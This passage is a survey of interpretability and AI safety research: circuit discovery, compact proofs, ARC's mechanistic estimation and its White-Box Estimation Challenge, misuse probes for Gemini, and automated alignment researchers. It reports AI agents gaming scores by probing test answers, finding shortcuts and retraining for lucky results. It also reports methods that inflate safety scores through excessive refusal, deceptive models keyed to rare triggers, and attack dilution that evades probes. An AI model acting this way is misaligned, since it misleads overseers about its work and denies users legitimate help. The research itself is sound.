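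Finding the smallest circuit is also computationally hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied many versions of the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. One version is to find a circuit, within a given size limit, that produces the same output as the whole network on a single given input. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The problem stays hard even when the number of layers is limited. Many versions also stay hard if the answer only has to be close to the best one, or if the method only has to be probably right.

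Adolfi and colleagues also found easier problems that are still useful. One is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one component it can't do without. If the components are removed one by one in a fixed order, some removal must turn a working circuit into a broken one, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. Binary search finds such a removal by testing the halfway stage, then repeating on whichever half starts with a working circuit and ends with a broken one. For 32,000 components, this takes about 15 tests. The circuit just before that removal solves the problem, but it can contain any number of unnecessary components.

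These hardness results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyze. Automatic provers regularly solve practical examples of NP-hard problems. Adolfi and colleagues still consider the worst case a useful guide, because existing search methods often give conflicting results and find circuits that fail on inputs other than those used to choose them.

### Circuits with guarantees

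Hadad and colleagues address this last failure with the verifier α,β-CROWN. They join the network to a copy in which everything outside the circuit is fixed at constant values, and give both the same input. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set amount for every input in a small region around each example. The search is still greedy, but it removes a component only if this proof succeeds.

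For comparison, the researchers ran the same search with a check on sampled inputs instead of the proof. They made 100 circuits with each method for each kind of image, then tested whether each circuit stayed faithful throughout the region.

| Images | Average size, sampled / proved | Faithful throughout, sampled / proved | Average time, sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 16.5 / 19.2 filters | 46.5% / 100% | 0.23 s / 50 min |
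| Handwritten digits | 12.6 / 15.8 neurons | 19.2% / 100% | 0.31 s / 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 / 29.6 filters | 27.6% / 100% | 0.11 s / 17 min |
| Runway views for a taxiing aircraft | 5.8 / 6.8 filters | 9.5% / 100% | 0.01 s / 3 min |

The circuits with guarantees were only slightly larger than the fragile ones, often by just a few components. A second set of experiments required each circuit to stay faithful for every replacement value in a range. Between a third and two thirds of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues had found using zeros or averages as replacement values passed this test.

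Requiring both guarantees at once can also improve the greedy search. In the toy network, the search got stuck because adding a component to a working circuit can break it, as when *v*₁ works alone but not together with *v*₂. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the range of replacement values, adding components never breaks a circuit that has both guarantees. The greedy search then always ends with a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed without breaking it.

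Proving that no smaller circuit exists takes a further step. Removing certain small groups of components breaks the network, so every working circuit must include at least one member of each group. If a solver finds that it takes at least nine components to include a member of every known group, no circuit with eight can work. If those nine also pass the verifier's test, they form a circuit of the smallest possible size. In some of the experiments, the circuit's size matched this lower bound.

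The guarantee is possible only for networks small enough for the verifier to handle, which rules out today's language models. It also means only that the circuit and the network give similar outputs in the region. In the toy network, all five of the smallest working circuits would pass, so a proof of faithfulness can't show which algorithm the network uses.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

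Researchers can also test an explanation by what it lets them prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average the models were right 99.92% of the time. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can prove a model's accuracy by trying them all, which requires no understanding of the model. Someone who understands the mechanism should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with far less calculation.

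Each model has one attention head, which gives every number in the input a weight and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 41 gets nearly 500 times the weight of 36. The largest number therefore dominates the output.

This understanding greatly reduces the number of cases. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and each one affects the output in the same way whatever the others are. A proof can therefore cover every input by examining only sequences with at most three different numbers. The most compact proofs also replace some of the model's tables of weights with simpler approximations. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies on each model, including these three:

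| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the parts of the model separately and check each exhaustively | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the details of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less calculation than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. This is strong evidence for the explanation behind it, because a wrong account of how the parts fit together would not have given such a good bound. Explanations that match the model closely also do better on this test. With a cruder method of limiting the effect of one part of the model, the provable accuracy fell to 0.0003%, although the proof was about as long as before.

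The main obstacle was noise, the small irregularities in the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. In practice they mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all push towards a wrong answer. This allowance grows as the noise passes through more components. Gross and colleagues identify noise as a key challenge for the whole approach, and these models had only one layer.

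A follow-up by Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross later in 2024 used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of rearranging five objects. Proofs based on its new explanation took about a third as long as trying every input, and they guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee on their own. Researchers can therefore use a proof-based score to choose between plausible explanations, at least for networks small enough to test exhaustively.

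### Replacing a network with code

If researchers fully understand a network, they should be able to write a program that does the same thing. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud et al., 2024) presents MIPS, a system that automatically writes such programs for recurrent networks, which read an input one item at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next.

Suppose such a network adds two binary numbers digit by digit. It only needs to remember whether to carry a 1. Its memory is a list of decimal numbers, but after training its values tend to cluster around two points, one for "carry" and one for "no carry". MIPS looks for such clusters and relabels them as whole numbers. It then records in a table how each state and input lead to the next state and output, and searches for a short formula that reproduces the whole table. Finally, it writes the result as Python code.

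MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 simple tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4, given examples of the same tasks, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 didn't. Current language models would surely do much better than GPT-4. MIPS is still interesting because it extracted each algorithm from a network's weights, without learning from human-written code.

The finished program is easy to read and check. But the method only works if the network's memory falls into a neat pattern of separate states, and it failed on almost half of these tasks, even though all of them have short solutions. A language model that stores millions of facts would not reduce to a short program even if the method worked perfectly. A program could also match the network's outputs while using a different algorithm, as the circuits in the toy example did.

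### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation led by Paul Christiano, avoids the problem of noise by looking for mechanistic estimates instead of proofs. The estimates are predictions of a network's behaviour, worked out from its weights, that are accurate on average but not guaranteed. Suppose 100 unexplained terms can each change an output by 1 in either direction. A proof has to allow for a total change of 100, but if the terms are unrelated, the typical change is only about 10, the square root of 100.

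A very small network shows how mechanistic estimation differs from sampling. Its two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are independent and random, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its output is ReLU(3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Estimating the average output to within about 0.01 by sampling takes roughly 85,000 runs of the network. A mechanistic estimate takes two steps. First, the sum inside the ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. Second, the average of the ReLU of such a curve is its standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.995.

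Researchers want such estimates mainly because sampling can't measure very rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case. If researchers know from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, they can estimate each probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results. If they miss a common cause when they analyze the structure, the answer could be far too low, as with the three tests for scheming described earlier.

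ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It states that for every network design there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing, provided it receives a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can be about as long as the network's own list of weights, and no human has to understand it. In symbols, the estimate *G* must satisfy

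average over *c* of (*G*(*c*) − *μ*(*c*))² ≤ *ε*² · average over *c* of *σ*²(*c*)

Here *c* is a randomly chosen question about the network, *μ*(*c*) is the true average output, and *σ*²(*c*) is the variance of the output. The estimator may use as much computing as 1/*ε*² runs of the network. If *ε* is 0.01, that is 10,000 runs, and the right-hand side is exactly the average squared error of sampling with that many runs. The question is chosen at random so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

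"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the working rule is that an estimate must never rely on the assumption that unchecked outputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a network takes 20 binary digits, so it has about a million possible inputs, and a basic analysis suggests an average output of 0. If 100 random inputs all give 1, sampling puts the average at 1. Without any further explanation, a mechanistic estimator must give the counterintuitive estimate of 100 in a million, or about 0.0001. The rule matters for alignment because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that people test. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects that there is a short explanation, and with it the estimator should give the right average.

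The principle is only that an explanation exists. In a stronger version, which would be more useful in practice, a computer can also find the explanation by monitoring the network's training, using no more computation than the training itself. Developers could then obtain the explanation by roughly doubling the computation they use.

### Random networks and AlgZoo

ARC has got furthest with networks whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons whose inputs follow a bell curve. After the first layer, the values inside the network no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the two-step calculation above isn't enough. The algorithm tracks the mean and variance of these values, the relationships between neurons, and further corrections that measure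 the departure from a bell curve. These quantities are called cumulants. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's and leaves out the smallest corrections.

The researchers proved that, for a network with *n* neurons per layer, the algorithm can be about *n* times as fast as sampling at the same accuracy. The proof applies to wide networks with a fixed number of layers, and only when the required accuracy is high enough. It also assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial, not a ReLU. In experiments with ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Its advantage was even greater for rare outputs. Depth makes the problem harder, and Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width. A public competition, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, also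 focuses on such networks.

Trained networks are much harder. To show how hard, the Alignment Research Center released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that do simple tasks. The write-up describes three recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| List length | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | over 99.99% | Full |
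| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

ARC uses surprise accounting to decide whether it fully understands a network. The method measures, in bits, how much remains unexplained. Confirming something that had a one-in-two chance of being true adds one bit, and confirming something with a one-in-1,024 chance adds ten. In the 10-parameter network, the researchers checked the signs of all ten parameters and the sizes of four of them, which added 14 bits. Checking which of two coefficients was larger in each of four regions added another 4. In two further regions, they found that the two coefficients were equal to within one part in 2,048, which added about 22 and brought the total to 40. From these facts they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, so the network's accuracy itself added almost no surprise.

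An explanation is full if its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that training used to choose the weights. Training probably had to make those two coefficients almost equal, so 40 bits seems reasonable here. The same method would fail on a deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and listing them all could take more bits than the weights contain.

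The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked out what five of them do. Several compute the largest number in the list so far with one number left out, which helps to find the second-largest number. For the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 3 or the 7 gives a maximum of 9, and leaving out the 9 gives 7, the second largest. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that was 99% accurate. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own version, or use what they knew to make a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. ARC says an estimate that matched sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough, and a full understanding would be harder still.

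### ARC's agenda and its critics

ARC hopes eventually to estimate the probability that a powerful AI will cause a catastrophe, and then to train the AI to reduce that estimate. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes two bets behind this plan. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, and mathematicians and physicists have nearly always eventually explained surprising patterns. The second, riskier bet is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, so that gradient descent could do both. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not.

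Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. These goals include finding explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real-world data, and using those explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months. That is unusually fast for an alignment agenda, and it is possible because ARC can check whether its estimates are more accurate than sampling.

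Other parts of the plan have no such test. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer lists the gaps. ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. It has spent little time on deciding what to align an AI to, which would require a mathematical function that scores outputs as good or bad. It also hopes to detect when a model produces a good-looking output for the wrong reasons, but nobody has managed to state this as a precise conjecture.

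A former ARC researcher doubts that the full plan can work, partly because some facts have no explanation inside a network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the name appeared that way in its training data. If the search for explanations accepts such facts without further analysis, it might also accept "the model behaves well when people ask it to", which it should investigate. Christiano replies that the search should prefer simple facts. The name takes up a tiny part of the model, whereas a rule that the model always behaves well is about as complicated as the whole model. ARC now plans to explain everything a network computes, and to use samples only to learn about the network's input data.

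Winer considers those samples safe to trust because nature, unlike the model, hasn't adapted to fool anyone. This argument weakens as more of the data comes from other AI systems. A deceptive model could also wait for a signal that almost never appears by chance, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise today. The true probability of a catastrophe on ordinary inputs would then be tiny, so even an accurate estimate would give no warning.

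Another difficulty comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC wants to watch the structure form during training.

### From toy models to large ones

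A method that can't fully explain a network with 432 parameters is very unlikely to fully explain a language model with a trillion. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so a complete explanation of one would have to include how it does them. The method might still find something useful in a large model, such as a component that becomes active when the model is about to give a false answer. Researchers can test a finding like this by experiment without explaining the rest of the network.

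Successes on small networks are weaker evidence about large ones. Gross and colleagues chose lists of four numbers because those were the longest for which they could check every input, and nobody can list every conversation a chatbot might have. Wu and colleagues' random networks contain none of the structure that training creates, and any dangerous behaviour would be part of that structure. To show that its estimates work on trained networks, ARC would need to beat sampling on one that is too complicated to analyse case by case. The 432-parameter network would be a good start.

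## Experiments in evolving programs that score well on safety tasks

Program search requires a score but not a full explanation of a network. In 2026, Google DeepMind, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Anthropic each chose a score for a safety task and had AI systems or outside competitors try to improve it. The scores improved every time. In some cases but not others, this brought the researchers closer to their underlying goals, which were to catch people who misuse a model, predict how a trained network behaves, or make a model behave better.

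### Probes that detect misuse

When a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations, for example to recognize requests for help with a cyberattack. Checking every request with a second language model could double a developer's costs, but a probe reuses numbers that the first model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job.

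The simplest kind of probe gives each token a score and raises an alarm if the prompt's average score exceeds a threshold. This fails when an attack makes up only a small part of a long prompt. Suppose the threshold is 1, five tokens in an attack score 20 each, and all other tokens score 0. In a prompt of 50 tokens, the average is 2, so the probe catches the attack. If the attacker adds 100,000 tokens of harmless code, the average falls to about 0.001. In tests on long prompts, this kind of probe missed 99% of attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%.

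AlphaEvolve started with an attention probe and repeatedly rewrote it to lower a weighted average of error rates. The main results use a version of this average that counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all requests are harmless. The AlphaEvolve run used slightly different weights. It tried about 2,500 designs and closed about half the gap in test error between the starting probe and the best possible probe.

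| Error on test prompts | Starting design | AlphaEvolve's design | Researchers' chosen design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 87.9% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by Gemini missed | 43.4% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Weighted test error | 3.53% | 2.53% | 2.64% |

AlphaEvolve's design has a slightly lower weighted error than the one the researchers chose from their own, but the two are statistically tied. In repeated simulations of training both designs, the hand-made one won 51% of the time. A variant of the hand-made design scored 2.50%. AlphaEvolve also arrived at the researchers' main idea, which is to use the highest scores in a prompt instead of the average so that harmless text can't dilute an attack.

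The score in this run left out long harmless prompts and jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training). AlphaEvolve's design did worse than the starting design on long harmless prompts and known jailbreaks, but better on jailbreaks that Gemini wrote for the test. Its overall error was still lower, mainly because it caught many more attacks in long prompts. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the figures come from one trained copy of each design.

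Chance also affected the search, because two copies of the same design get different scores if they start training from different random weights. A search that keeps the highest scorers will therefore keep lucky copies as well as good designs. If 2,500 designs were equally good and luck changed their scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the top scorer would look about 0.7 points better than it was. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large improvement early in their run came from this kind of luck, and the final designs gained less on the test data than their scores during the run had suggested. The researchers reduced the problem by training several copies of each design. Averaging the scores of four copies halves the noise, but each evaluation then takes four times as much compute.

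In a separate run that searched for jailbreaks, the evaluator counted a missing response as a success until the researchers changed the rule. Surprises like this were common, and most of their advice is about the evaluator. They start with a short run and compare the score with measurements that the search isn't trying to improve. If the two disagree, they find out why and fix the evaluator before starting a longer run. This takes a lot of work, even though the search is automatic. They think the method is promising for safety problems that can be reduced to one number or a few numbers.

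Google has already drawn on the findings for the probes it uses in Gemini. But the paper's techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence. Results on a fixed set of test prompts are a poor predictor of how well a probe will work against such attackers, because they will look for whatever it misses.

### A contest to predict random networks

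In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, ARC opened part of its research to competitors. Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random multilayer perceptron and must predict the average output of every neuron in the last layer when the inputs are normally distributed. ARC ran the contest with the platform AIcrowd, and in Phase 1 they compared the predictions with averages over roughly a billion runs of each network. An entry had only enough computing for about 65,000 runs, which it could use for sampling, analysing the weights, or both.

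The networks and prizes changed between Phase 1 and Phase 2 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026, and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Weights | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Arithmetic operations allowed per network | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
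| Prizes for the best scores | $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 | $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 |
| Prize for the best algorithmic idea | $10,000 | $20,000 |

For each network, AIcrowd calculates the score as

score = *E* · max(0.5, *C*/*B*)

where *E* is the mean squared error of the predictions, *C* is the computing the entry used and *B* is the budget. Lower scores are better, and the final score is the average over all the networks. If an entry breaks the rules on a network or crashes, its predictions for that network count as zeros.

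With this formula, doubling the number of samples halves the squared error but also doubles *C*/*B*, so ordinary sampling gets the same score anywhere between half the budget and all of it. To do better, an entrant needs a method that is more accurate for the same number of operations.

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center said it strongly expected the best algorithms to be mechanistic and avoid sampling entirely. However, AIcrowd reported that the best-performing methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling.

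*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a good example of such a method, a Phase 1 entry that runs each network on the same fixed set of inputs, which the entrant chose in advance using spherical cubature. The networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output. A program therefore needs to sample only the input's direction and can account for the input's length exactly.

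Cubature uses evenly spread directions. In two dimensions, the six corners of a regular hexagon are suitable because the average of any polynomial of degree five or less over the corners equals its average over the whole circle through them. For example, on a circle of radius 1 with one corner at *x* = 1, the average of *x*⁴ is 3/8 in both cases. For *x*⁶, the averages are 0.344 over the corners and 0.313 over the circle. The entry uses a set of points with the same degree-five property in 256 dimensions. A ReLU network isn't a polynomial, so the estimate isn't exact, but its errors are smaller than those of random sampling. The entry also saves computing by using a faster method of matrix multiplication. On the public test networks, it scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, about 4.2 times as good as ordinary sampling.

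That improves accuracy, but it does little for the Alignment Research Center's main goal of estimating the chance of failures too rare to appear in samples. Inputs chosen without looking at the weights can easily miss such a failure, however evenly they are spread.

The result also depends on the shape of the network, because depth makes ARC's method less accurate. The ratio of depth to width was 1/64 in ARC's earlier experiments with ReLU networks, but 1/8 in Phase 1, which used 32 layers of width 256. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to help methods like ARC's compete, which brought the ratio back to 1/64. They still expected 16 layers to be a challenge. Phase 1 therefore shows only that sampling is hard to beat on narrow, deep networks.

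The organisers had to prevent entrants from gaming the measurements of both computation and accuracy. A software library counts the arithmetic operations, and ARC warned from the start that entrants could hack it, for example by altering the counts in memory. In Phase 1, entries could do calculations outside the library, but the organisers counted the time these took against the entry. In Phase 2, AIcrowd banned such calculations, along with compiled code and parallel threads, and allowed only 0.4 seconds per network for the program's own bookkeeping. For the final ranking, the organisers run each team's chosen entry on new networks, so an entry can't gain by fitting the public ones.

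The Alignment Research Center (ARC) encouraged entrants to use language models, partly to find out how far AI could improve a well-defined score. It was unsure whether strong entries written mostly by AI would teach it anything general, a concern that the separate prize for ideas addresses. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) require entrants to be open about how much of their code and write-up came from a language model, and ask them to label any explanation they haven't checked. ARC prefers new mechanistic ideas to heavy sampling, and it is less interested in AI-optimised code unless someone can work out what the code does. Entrants also used AI to follow one another's work. One entrant, jamesrahenry, compiled *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026) from the public write-ups with a language model's help.

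When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on unseen networks. Phase 2 closed to entries on 17 October, and the organisers promised a report with the final leaderboard and a classification of the methods. ARC cares more about how the methods compare than about who won, because the comparison can show whether analysing the weights helped on the wider networks.

Even a clear win for analysis would be only a first step. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the work on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which Hilton expects to be much harder.

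There is also a limit to how much better than sampling a mechanistic method can be in general. After *n* samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/*n*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that the sum of its squared errors is finite. On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) announced in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that the conjecture is false. An internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample and the disproof. The researchers did find estimators with a finite sum for several kinds of problem, such as estimating what fraction of possible answers satisfies a random logical formula. The counterexample doesn't refute ARC's original principle, which requires a mechanistic estimator only to match sampling. The AI's disproof settled a precise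 question about ARC's agenda, whereas the sampling methods in the contest only improved the score.

### Automated researchers and a weak teacher

AlphaEvolve relies mainly on scores to decide which programs to develop further. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are general language-model agents that also plan experiments, read training logs and share their findings. If a good idea scores badly because of one wrong setting, an evolutionary search might abandon it, whereas an agent can find the fault in the logs and try again. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, give this as a reason to prefer agents, although they base it on preliminary tests.

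Their study, from April 2026, concerns how people could train AI systems more capable than themselves. A small network stands in for the people. It labels training examples, with some mistakes, and a larger network learns from these labels. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the larger network achieves:

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

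The best accuracy is what the larger network reaches when it trains on correct labels. The score is 0.75 if the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75%, and the best accuracy is 80%.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents improved faster when each began with a different research direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

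The agents could submit predictions and see their score as often as they liked, so the test data was no longer independent of the search. Some agents used the scores to extract the correct answers to the five questions on which they were least certain. They changed their answer to one question at a time and submitted again. If the score rose, the new answer was correct. Limiting the number of submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

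On other tasks, the agents found shortcuts that avoided the research problem. They checked solutions to coding problems by writing tests and running the code. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers had set aside harder mathematics and coding questions to catch methods that didn't generalise, but the shortcuts worked on those too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing a method on entirely new datasets.

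The researchers tested two of the agents' methods from the chat task on mathematics and coding. The method with the highest score worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the larger network's initial guesses, which were much worse there. The researchers also tried a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they adapted the method badly, so the result doesn't show that it can't work on large models. Still, the increase from 0.23 to 0.97 on one dataset is a poor guide to how much the same work would improve a commercial model.

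### Ten alignment failures

The next study took more care to make higher scores carry over to other tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known alignment failures to fix in small open models. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent wrote a training method and used it to train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model.

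The agents improved a score that combined results from three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, its score is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 43%. If it closes 90% on two and nothing on the third, its score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving on only one benchmark.

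Chen and colleagues report these results for the best methods:

| Failure | What the model does | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
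| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
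| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These gains carried over better than those in the April study. For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains remained when the researchers applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also used Petri, a test in which one AI system invents new situations, holds a conversation with the model and judges how it behaves. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure.

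Using several benchmarks seems to have made a large difference. When agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on it, but closed only 2% on a second benchmark for the same failure and made the model worse on a third. Similarly, three teams working on jailbreaks each improved on their own benchmark, but their best methods had almost no average effect on the benchmarks they hadn't used.

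Agents can also raise a safety score by making a model refuse more requests. In the jailbreak experiment, one method left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers rejected such methods, even when they scored much higher than the acceptable ones. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents tried to fix ten failures at once. The best acceptable method scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0 and would have been chosen without the check for refusals, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

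The main experiments also tested whether each model had lost other abilities, but the test could detect only large losses. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten of the best methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. None of these drops was statistically significant with 200 test questions, so the methods passed. A developer would need a larger test before using any of these methods.

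Another set of AI monitors looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier score, much as AlphaEvolve kept lucky copies of its probes. None of the cheating attempts is among the ten methods that Chen and colleagues report. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so this low rate may not hold for a system that is.

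The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts per failure, while the people had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it. Still, it shows that agents can test far more ideas than people can, at a cost of about $4 an hour for the language model.

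In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The best solution needed only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score itself, so this result is less convincing than the main experiments, which had an independent check.

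### How much a higher score was worth

For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri rates behaviour from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with a method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Trained with a method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Trained with a method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
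| Trained with the winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in behaviour came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. For deception, the winning method was no better than one from the middle, and the method near the bottom made the model worse, even though its score was above zero. Four methods for each failure are too few to show whether the benefit stops above the middle or only grows more slowly. But a developer who saw only the scores would have expected the winner to be much safer than the middle method.

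Luck explains part of the difference between score and result in the probe experiment, but it matters much less in ARC's contest, because the organisers can test each entry on as many new networks as they like. An entry with a lower error therefore does predict random networks better, but this doesn't show that its method will work on trained ones. The probe researchers did test their designs on the kind of model they wanted to protect, but with attacks they had collected in advance.

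Anthropic's August study came closest to improving the behaviour its score was meant to measure, because the researchers checked the same kind of behaviour in new situations and on larger models. Its success depended on choices people made before the search began, especially which benchmarks to combine. Chen and colleagues argue that this work is relatively safe to automate because a benchmark score, rather than a fallible person's judgement, determines whether a fix works. But their own experiments with single benchmarks show that the results depend heavily on a person's choice of benchmark, and they found it hard to predict which choice would generalise.

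Researchers also already know how to provoke the ten failures. If a new model develops an unfamiliar failure, the agents have no score to improve until someone builds a test for it. Even with a test, progress could be slow, because some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes 30 minutes, but far fewer when each takes days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

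## Cases in which a checker accepted the wrong thing

A machine-checked proof can mislead people, just as a safety score can improve while a model's behaviour stays the same. Three such problems occurred with Lean in 2026: the kernel had a bug, a formal statement differed from the one people intended, and a correct formal proof differed from the written argument that readers study.

### Bugs in the kernel

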